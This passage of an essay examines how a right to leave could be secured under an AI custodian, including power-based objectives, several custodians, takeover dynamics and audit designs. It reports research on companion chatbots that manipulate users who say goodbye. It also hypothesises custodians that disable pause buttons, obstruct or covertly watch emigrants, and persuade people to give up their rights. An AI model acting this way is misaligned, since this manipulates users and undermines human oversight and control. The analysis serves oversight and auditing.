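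More options don't always help either, because people make mistakes. Suppose she is eleven times as likely to pick the option that serves her goal as any particular wrong one. Her power is then greatest with ten options, and an eleventh would lower it slightly. If leaving were the eleventh, the AI would have a small reason to take it away.

The measure also takes the AI's behaviour as given, so she gets the same score whether the AI is certain to let her go or unable to stop her. Matthew Kramer, who gave the example of the friendly giant in the hills, might accept this, but Philip Pettit would say that a slave isn't free just because her master is kind.

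When life with the AI is much better than life without it, the objective can even give the AI a reason to prevent leaving. Suppose the woman has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and would have 90 without it. If she couldn't have any of the outside lives while staying, the option to leave adds log₂(2¹⁰⁰ + 2⁹⁰) − 100, or about 0.0014 bits, while she stays. Leaving for good would reduce her power by 10 bits. On a simple comparison of bits, the AI should keep the option open only if the chance that she will use it is below about one in 7,000. The objective's extra penalty for periods of low power would lower that threshold further.

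Heitzig and Potham get a much more favorable result when they use the same two numbers for a button that pauses the AI. The AI leaves the button working if it expects her to pause it on fewer than about one occasion in eleven. This threshold is far higher than one in 7,000 because of how they count goals. In their example, she can combine any goal with having the AI paused or running, so the button adds one full bit. They acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure.

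The AI would usually disable a second button that destroyed it, because a person who pressed it would permanently lose the AI's help. For the same reason, it would presumably prefer that emigrants be able to come back. It would also have good reason to improve life outside, since the less a person loses by leaving, the less the AI gains by keeping her.

The design would give more weight to the right to leave if the AI assumed that it may one day break down or become corrupt. Heitzig and Potham suggest this addition so that the AI avoids making people too dependent on it. Suppose the AI has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and people would then have 90 bits if they had somewhere independent to go and only 10 if they didn't. Such a place is worth an expected 0.8 bits, more than 500 times the 0.0014 bits that leaving was worth as an ordinary option.

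All of this is still theory. Heitzig and Potham prove their results for small, simplified situations, leave tests in larger ones to later work, and ask other researchers to look for flaws. In their proposal the AI also guarantees the freedom to leave, and it would let people go only as long as it calculated that this was the better choice.

### A guarantor nobody can overrule

To protect the daughter in Alexander's essay, a guarantor must be able to defeat any community that tries to keep her, including any run by AIs. A guarantor that strong could also take away the right to leave. It could do this without imprisoning anyone itself, by no longer issuing tickets and letting the communities keep people in.

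The human version of UniGov avoided this problem because it was stronger than any one community but weaker than many of them together. A superintelligent guarantor might be stronger than all of them combined. People could try to restrain it by having several AI custodians, setting limits before they hand over power, or keeping some resources out of the AI's reach.

### Several custodians

Suppose three AIs each run part of the world, and each promises to take in anyone who wants to leave the other two. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of turning against emigration, the chance that all three will is one in a thousand. But if they are near copies of one another, whatever turns one against emigration will probably turn the others too, and the chance that all three will may be close to 10 per cent.

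Even very different AIs may find it convenient to agree to send back each other's emigrants, as states sometimes do with fugitives. Letting people leave protects them only if at least one AI wants to receive them. If AIs don't need people, it is hard to say why one would, apart from kindness.

The balance may not last either. Tegmark asks why several superintelligences should stay in balance for thousands of years, when they might merge or the smartest might take over. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common argument that the balance would end much sooner. On this argument, once AI systems do most AI research, a better system improves faster, so the leader keeps pulling further ahead.

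To illustrate with invented figures, suppose two AIs start at levels of 100 and 110, and each improves in a year by a percentage equal to its level. After one year they are at 200 and 231, and after three they are at 4,200 and about 6,600, so a 10 per cent lead has grown to 57 per cent. Amadori and colleagues also describe a group of experts who expect no such runaway advantage. If those experts are right, several AIs could check one another for longer, but AIs would also be less likely to be running the world.

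Physics may help keep power divided. Tegmark points out that a signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return. To a small AI performing an operation every billionth of a second, this would feel like four months. A single AI that controlled the planet would therefore have to leave many decisions to its parts, and might have trouble preventing them from rebelling. An emigrant might get help from a part that disagreed with the rest, but she could hardly rely on it.

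### Limits fixed before the handover

People can set terms much more easily before they hand over power than afterwards. Tegmark's dictator values human diversity because its makers built it to, which is partly why the sectors exist. Its makers could presumably have built it to let people leave as well.

They would have had to word the limit very carefully. Yampolskiy describes the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to phrase common wishes so that nothing could go wrong with them. Its wish for immortality specifies how fast injuries must heal, allows no more than ten consecutive days of illness, and defines a year by an international standard as of 2006. Yampolskiy still considers it far from foolproof. A promise that people may leave is just as hard to word, because Tegmark's dictator could keep a promise to let everybody leave their sector and still have power over them all.

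If nobody can change the wording of the right to leave, any mistake in it will be permanent, but if people can change it, the AI may persuade them to give up the right. Tegmark expects superintelligent AIs that want land in the human-only zones to encourage political campaigns to allow its sale. They could encourage a campaign to repeal the right to leave in the same way.

Someone also has to hold the AI to its terms once it has power. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI would generally make binding commitments if it could, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. But their proof assumes that the AI can be bound. If the AI keeps its promise only because its makers made it want to, people depend on it continuing to want that. This may be quite safe if the makers did their work well, but the Culture's humans already depend on their AIs in the same way.

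### Resources beyond the custodian's reach

The remaining answer is to give people what they would need to live without the custodian, such as land, ships and factories, and to keep it where the custodian can't take it back. Alexander's colonists get their own ships, and the people in Tegmark's human-only zones own their land.

Ownership is weak protection because it works only while others respect it. Tegmark doubts that superintelligent machines would keep respecting the property of humans they didn't need. Even if they did, he thinks they could buy much of the land. A couple who had rejected AI all their lives might sell a field to save a sick child. The sale would be voluntary, but if enough families did the same, nobody would have an AI-free place to go.

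Distance is a better barrier, because an AI on Earth can't manage daily life on a planet circling another star when its instructions take years to arrive. But it could send a ship carrying copies of itself, which might arrive before the colonists. The colonists would also have to leave with their own ship and supplies before the AI had any reason to stop them.

But if the colonists get out of the guarantor's reach, it can no longer protect them from one another. Charles Cockell's worry about whoever controls the air applies to their habitat too, and anyone who wants to leave it will need outside help. Suppose the colony is twenty light years from Earth, and its leaders lock up a sixteen-year-old girl who has asked to leave. If she sends a message to Earth that day and a rescue ship sets off from there as soon as the message arrives, she will be at least fifty-six when the ship reaches her.

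## Writing and checking a right to leave an AI custodian

A novel can simply say that anyone may leave, but under a real AI custodian somebody would have to apply that rule to a woman with two children, a heart condition and nowhere to stay. On an imagined island of two million people, a custodian runs housing, medicine and transport, and the islanders ask a committee to draft a right to leave. Somebody strong enough to make the custodian honour the right has agreed to do so, though getting that agreement may be the hardest part. The committee still has to settle what people may leave, what they may take, where they will go, who hears disputes, what children learn, whether people may return, and whether the custodian may watch them afterwards. It also has to identify the decisions that nobody can escape by leaving. An auditor will need to know what would count as failure on each of these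 points.

### What people may leave

The committee could let people leave a service, a territory or all AI influence. Someone who leaves a service stays at home but, for example, sees a human doctor instead of the custodian's. Her life changes little, but the custodian still runs her housing and transport. Someone who leaves the territory no longer depends on the custodian's services, but she loses her home. Corin, who wanted to live where no Mind had power over him, would ask to leave all AI influence. No committee can honestly promise that, because even on a farm without electricity he would sell his grain at prices that AI traders help to set.

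European law already contains a modest right to refuse. Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application and no human looks at it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives her a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects her about as seriously. *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, the part of the regulation that contains the article, allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, or if the law authorises it and protects her interests. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists her express consent as the remaining exception, and adds that the safeguards may include a right to human intervention.

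Lawyers disagree about how much work she has to do herself. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, explain that the article can be read as a prohibition or as a right of the person concerned. If it is a prohibition, the bank must not decide this way unless an exception applies. If it is only a right, people who never object may get the automated decision anyway. (The UK has replaced the article with new provisions, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, but it remains in force in the EU.)

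Even on the stricter reading, this falls well short of a right to leave. A human reviews the woman's application, but he works for the same bank, which still decides whether she gets the loan. The article also covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, so it stops applying once an employee plays a real part, even if he nearly always agrees with the software. Nor does it help with decisions that concern everyone, such as where to build a hospital. On the island, the exceptions could cover almost everything, because residents would have housing contracts, the custodian's founding law would authorise its decisions, and most people would tick a box to consent. A committee that borrowed the article would have to narrow these exceptions.

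Some Swiss cantons have come closer to a right to live without digital services. In June 2023, 94 per cent of voters in Geneva approved a right to "digital integrity". Under the canton's constitution, this includes "the right to an offline life", as quoted by International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. Neuchâtel followed in November 2024 with 91.5 per cent in favour, on a turnout of under 29 per cent (The Swiss Times, *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity*, 2024). According to Swissinfo, the right to an offline life means state services can never become entirely digital. Supporters in Neuchâtel also wanted the administration to keep a human contact person (The Swiss Times, *Neuchâtel votes on the right to digital integrity*).

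Campaigners in Zurich, who handed in their signatures in August 2024, asked for more, including a right "not to be judged by a machine". According to IamExpat's *The right to be offline*, their proposal would also keep bank accounts, patient records, public transport and dealings with government available to people without an internet connection.

Someone who uses an offline right still deals with the same state, and the clerk who takes her letter may type it into the system she wanted to avoid. Offline services also cost more per person when fewer people use them. If a public counter costs a million francs a year and 100,000 people use it, the cost is 10 francs per person. If only 1,000 use it, the cost is 1,000 francs per person, and the government will be tempted to cut its hours, perhaps to one morning a week. That would be legal if the constitution requires only that the counter exist.

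The committee should write one right to leave a service and another to leave the territory, and set a standard for the human-run alternative, such as a maximum waiting time. To check the first right, auditors could follow some people who have refused the custodian's medical care. If their human doctor can order only the tests that the custodian approves, the custodian still controls their care.

### What happens when someone says goodbye

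A person who has decided to leave has to tell somebody, and if she tells the custodian, it can try to talk her out of going. Companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, provide some evidence of what can happen then.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11 and 23 per cent contained a farewell, and the share sometimes exceeded half among people who had exchanged many messages. The researchers then tested six popular apps, using the AI model GPT-4o to play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said something like "I think I'll log off now".

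Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted that she would miss something, or implied that they would be hurt if she left. Others pressed her with questions, ignored the goodbye, or role-played holding her back. Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 37.4 per cent were manipulative, with rates from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

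An experiment then tested whether these replies keep people in the conversation. In it, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received one of six replies at random. They could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. After a plain goodbye, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After the least effective manipulative reply, a plea that the chatbot existed solely for the user, they still stayed for 42 seconds.

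People stayed because the hint made them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. Anger explained some of the extra messages, as people argued with the chatbot or told it off. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. In a further experiment, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of chatting as after fifteen.

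The hint, which was the most effective tactic, was also the least likely to make people want to leave the app. In a last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 out of 100 when the chatbot role-played grabbing the user's arm, 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the hint. People rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they were no more likely to say they would leave. An auditor who relied on complaints would therefore miss the most effective tactic while catching clumsier ones.

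Warnings about manipulation may help. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research for a talk by De Freitas, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. Nearly all users already know they are talking to a machine, but *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports that most of the recent American state bills on chatbots require regular reminders of this.

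### How far the apps resemble a custodian

We can't use the companion-app figures to estimate how many people a custodian would talk out of emigrating. The audit used simulated users, and the experiments measured a few extra minutes of chat, not whether anyone gave up the app. Someone who stays for 98 seconds still leaves the same day. Emigration takes weeks, so a person has time to sleep on the decision and discuss it with family.

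The motives differ too. Most of these apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or purchases, so they gain when people stay. A custodian that needs nobody would not profit from her staying. But it might sincerely think that she would be worse off elsewhere, and it would be far better able than an app to change her mind, because it would know her medical history, her friends and probably which of her worries to bring up.

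The study does show that a system can keep people longer than they meant to stay without giving them anything they enjoy. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether designers asked for these replies or the models picked them up in training. An auditor therefore can't just read the custodian's instructions. She has to test its replies, as they did. A custodian that knew every resident would easily recognise an invented one, so she would need real islanders who were willing to apply to leave.

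AI developers' charters address part of the problem. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, dated January 2026, sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. Claude should respect people's right to make even risky decisions within their own purview, though it may voice concern. It should not encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Businesses may build companion characters on Claude, but regardless of their instructions, Claude should by default not exploit users' emotions or create false urgency against their interests. It should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says the company's framework defines how its models should "respect user freedom".

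A custodian that behaved as Anthropic describes would state its concerns and let the woman go. But a company's aims for its model don't yet give her a right she can enforce. Anthropic warns that training may fall short of the document and expects to revise it, perhaps in important ways. The islanders would need similar promises in a law that the custodian's makers couldn't change alone.

When a person asks to leave, the committee could let the custodian write one statement of the facts, which an independent adviser would check and go through with her. Her request would then go ahead unless she cancelled it with the adviser. This would be better than forbidding the custodian to discuss the request with her. A ban would prevent manipulation, but the custodian may know that her new country has none of the insulin she needs, and it would be cruel to keep this from her. The rule would also be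 better than letting the custodian argue for as long as she is willing to listen, which would give a very persuasive system plenty of time to work out how to manipulate her. The rule would have failed if many people still withdrew their requests after private conversations with the custodian.

### Luggage and a destination

The simplest rule on resources would let people take what they can carry. It keeps dangerous equipment on the island and costs almost nothing, but people without savings or relatives abroad would still find it very hard to leave. At the other extreme, each leaver could take an equal share of the island's common wealth. If that wealth were 400 billion and the population two million, each share would be 200,000. An equal share is attractive where people built the wealth themselves, and a thousand departures would barely reduce the total. But if half the population left,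 the island would have to sell or divide its hospitals. A large enough payment would also tempt contented people to go.

A fixed grant avoids most of these problems, provided the law defines it by what it buys. Two years' rent, food and medicine at the destination would give most people time to settle. If the law named a sum of 20,000 and prices rose by 4 per cent a year, the grant would buy only about two-thirds as much after ten years, without anyone voting to cut it. Auditors should look at who leaves, because if nearly all of them have savings or family abroad, the grant is too small.

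Equipment needs its own rule, because a departing group may want a factory more than money. The receiving society has the most to fear from dangerous machines, so it should help the committee list what people may not take. People could take anything else. A vaguer rule against "unfair advantages" would let the custodian object even to a water filter.

The committee could leave people to find their own destination, make treaties with other societies, or reserve some land outside the custodian's control. The first option suits the young and skilled. A treaty offers people a working society with schools and neighbours, but its government may change its mind about accepting them. Reserved land is always open in principle, but a settlement of 300 people may have only one doctor, who may also leave. It would make sense to have at least two treaties and keep the land as a last resort.

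The custodian's own figures could easily hide a failure of the right to leave. Suppose it issues 500 exit permits in a year, but only 60 of the people who get them find anywhere to live. It can still truthfully report that it let everyone go, so auditors should count the people who find a home elsewhere.

### Who settles disputes

The custodian will dispute some requests to leave. It may claim that a man is dangerous, that a woman doesn't understand what she is asking for, or that a couple is abducting a grandchild. If the custodian settled these disputes itself, it would be judging its own case, even though it knows more about these people than any court does and could decide within seconds.

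Human judges are the obvious alternative, but with them the difficulty with Article 22 is worse. A judge who sees only the custodian's file will usually agree with the custodian. If the custodian also pays her salary and treats her son's asthma, she may hesitate to disagree even when she has doubts. Judges from the receiving society would depend on the custodian less, but they may prefer not to let poor or sick people in. A mixed panel with its own investigators would at least have several sources of information, and its members would have different biases.

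The default matters as much as who decides. If a person needs permission to leave, every delay keeps her on the island. The committee could instead write a rule that lets her leave after 30 days unless the panel has found a reason to stop her. The custodian could ask for an emergency hold on someone who seemed about to commit a crime, but the hold would lapse after two weeks unless the panel renewed it.

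Somebody also has to carry out the panel's orders. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them. If the AIs that ran the island's ferries took the same view, they might refuse an unlawful order to leave a passenger behind. But copies of one model would probably all make the same decision, so some of the ferries should have human crews.

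If the custodian won all 200 disputes in a year, the panel might be siding with it regardless of the facts, or the custodian might only contest cases in which it is right. Auditors could find out by secretly adding to the panel's caseload 20 old cases, with the names changed, in which the custodian had plainly broken the rules. If the panel sided with the custodian in 15 of them, it would be failing to protect people from the custodian.

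### What children learn, and when they may choose

Children could hear about leaving from their parents, the custodian or people who have left. Parents may not mention it, and the custodian may not tell them everything. People who left and did well will make it sound easier than it is, so schools should also invite some who came back.

Fixing the age at which a child may leave alone, at 18 for example, gives a rule that is easy to check but wrong for some children. Individual assessment would fit each child better, but it would give the assessors a great deal of power. The committee could introduce the choice in stages, with visits abroad at 14, a trial year at 17 and a free decision at 18. Few people know at 18 how they will want to live at 40, so the offer should stay open.

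Until then the custodian should have no private role in the decision. De Freitas and colleagues note that adolescents make up a large share of companion-app users and may be easier to influence emotionally, though they tested only adults. A girl who has confided in the custodian since she was six may find it harder to disappoint the custodian than to disappoint her parents.

Children who leave with their parents should get the same guarantee as Tamsin's son, a place at home that stays open, perhaps until they are 25.

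To check this, auditors could ask a thousand 17-year-olds to name one place they could move to and explain how to apply. If only 200 could do it, the lessons would have failed. It would also be a bad sign if most of them gave the same reason for staying in nearly the same words.

### Return and contact afterwards

A ban on returning has some merit. A village that takes emigrants in needs to know that they won't leave whenever the harvest is bad, and the islanders may resent people who come home only for operations. But a ban makes leaving much riskier. A woman who is 70 per cent sure that she would be happier elsewhere might reasonably go only if she could come back.

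Free return is therefore the better rule if the option to leave is to be real, perhaps with a limit on how often people may collect the grant. The right to return must not depend on good behaviour. If the custodian could refuse to take back people who had criticised it, emigrants would watch what they said for the rest of their lives. Auditors should compare people who have come back with neighbours of the same age who never left, because if the returners wait longer for housing or get worse jobs, others will notice and decide not to leave.

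Leavers are still in the custodian's power if it may watch them and step in whenever it thinks fit, as Contact may. But a complete ban on watching would leave the receiving society to deal with a poisoner whom the custodian could have identified. The committee could allow the custodian to pass on a specific warning, with the evidence, and let the receiving society decide what to do. Leavers could ask for help, and the custodian could rescue them only at their request or, for a child, on an order from the panel.

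A breach would be hard to detect, because good surveillance goes unnoticed, but there might still be clues. Suppose a man loses his job abroad on a Monday and on Tuesday receives a friendly letter from the island about vacancies at home. One such letter could be a coincidence, but 40 would suggest that the custodian was watching.

### Decisions that nobody can leave

Some decisions would affect people wherever they went. If the custodian builds a more powerful successor, changes the climate or releases an engineered microbe, even people who have moved to the far side of the world have to live with the result. The committee could ask whether each kind of decision would still affect someone who had moved to the most distant place on the list. If it would, the freedom to leave doesn't protect people from that decision, and they need a say in it.

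That raises the question of who votes. Residents pay for most decisions and know the island, so they may object to emigrants voting on its buses. But emigrants have as much at stake as anyone in decisions about the successor AI, and so do people who never lived there. A reasonable rule would let only residents vote on local matters and let everyone affected vote on the rest. It could also require a large majority for steps that nobody can undo.

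A few islanders need a say in everything because they can't leave. One man is nursing his dying mother, and another depends on a treatment available only on the island. The law could list such people and give them their own representatives, who could at least delay the decisions that would burden them most.

The rules on leaving also need protection. If the custodian or a majority could tighten them overnight, people would lose the option to leave just when they had most reason to use it. Any new restriction should take effect only after a year in which everyone may still leave under the old terms.

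Auditors could check whether votes bind the custodian by having it deposit a sealed copy of its plans before each vote. If none of 40 votes required it to change a plan, the residents might agree with it, or it might be asking them only questions that don't threaten its plans.

### Auditing 1,000 requests

Suppose the island allows requests to take up to 30 days and lets the custodian talk freely to people who apply. In the first year, 1,000 people ask to leave the territory.

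| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Granted, and left within 30 days | 520 |
| Delayed, but left before the end of the year | 80 |
| Delayed, and still waiting at the end of the year | 80 |
| Abandoned the request after the custodian persuaded them | 320 |

Of the 600 who left, 150 returned within a year, so 450 of the original 1,000 were still away.

The custodian could truthfully announce that it had refused nobody and that only 0.03 per cent of two million residents had left. The 160 delays broke the rules, whatever the reason for them. The rest of the table fits either an island where people are happy to stay or one where leaving is badly obstructed.

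On the happy island, only 1,000 people want to leave, and all of them apply. Of these, 320 learn something that changes their minds, and are grateful for it. On the obstructed island, 60,000 people want to leave, but 59,000 of them never apply because they think it is hopeless, can't afford it or don't know how. The other 1,000 apply, and the custodian wears 320 of them down. The records of both islands show 1,000 requests and 600 departures. Even a perfect record with the people who applied would give no information about the 59,000 who didn't.

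Several other figures would help to tell the islands apart.

| Further figure | Contentment | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the 320, a year later | Most are glad they stayed | Many still want to go |
| Waiting times | Similar for everyone | Longer for the custodian's critics |
| Reasons for coming back | They preferred the island | Money or permits ran out |
| Departures after the grant doubles | Rise a little | Rise sharply |
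| Wish to leave among people who never applied | Rare | Common |

Some of these could mislead. A bigger grant may attract people who mainly want the money, and those who stayed may say they are glad because they don't want to admit a mistake. The next year, auditors could examine persuasion more directly by randomly assigning half of 1,000 new applicants to talk to the custodian as before and half to hear the same facts from an independent adviser.

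About 160 of the custodian's 500 should withdraw again. If about 150 of the adviser's 500 also withdraw, the facts account for nearly all the withdrawals. If only 40 do, roughly 120 people stayed because of something else in their conversations with the custodian. The custodian might explain the facts better than the adviser, so auditors would also have to read the conversations for signs of pressure.

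The share of people who want to leave but never applied, measured among all who never applied, is the most informative figure in the table and the hardest to get. Someone who thinks the custodian reads her answers may claim to be happy, and the obstructed island would then look like the happy one. Pollsters can reduce this problem by having each person toss a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers "yes, I want to leave" whatever she thinks, and if it lands tails, she tells the truth, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether she wants to leave.

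On the happy island, where 0.05 per cent want to leave, about 5,003 of 10,000 people would answer yes. On the obstructed island, where 3 per cent want to leave, about 5,150 would answer yes. Chance would usually move the total by about 50 either way, so a sample of 10,000 would distinguish the islands fairly reliably. But people have to toss the coin where the custodian can't see the result.
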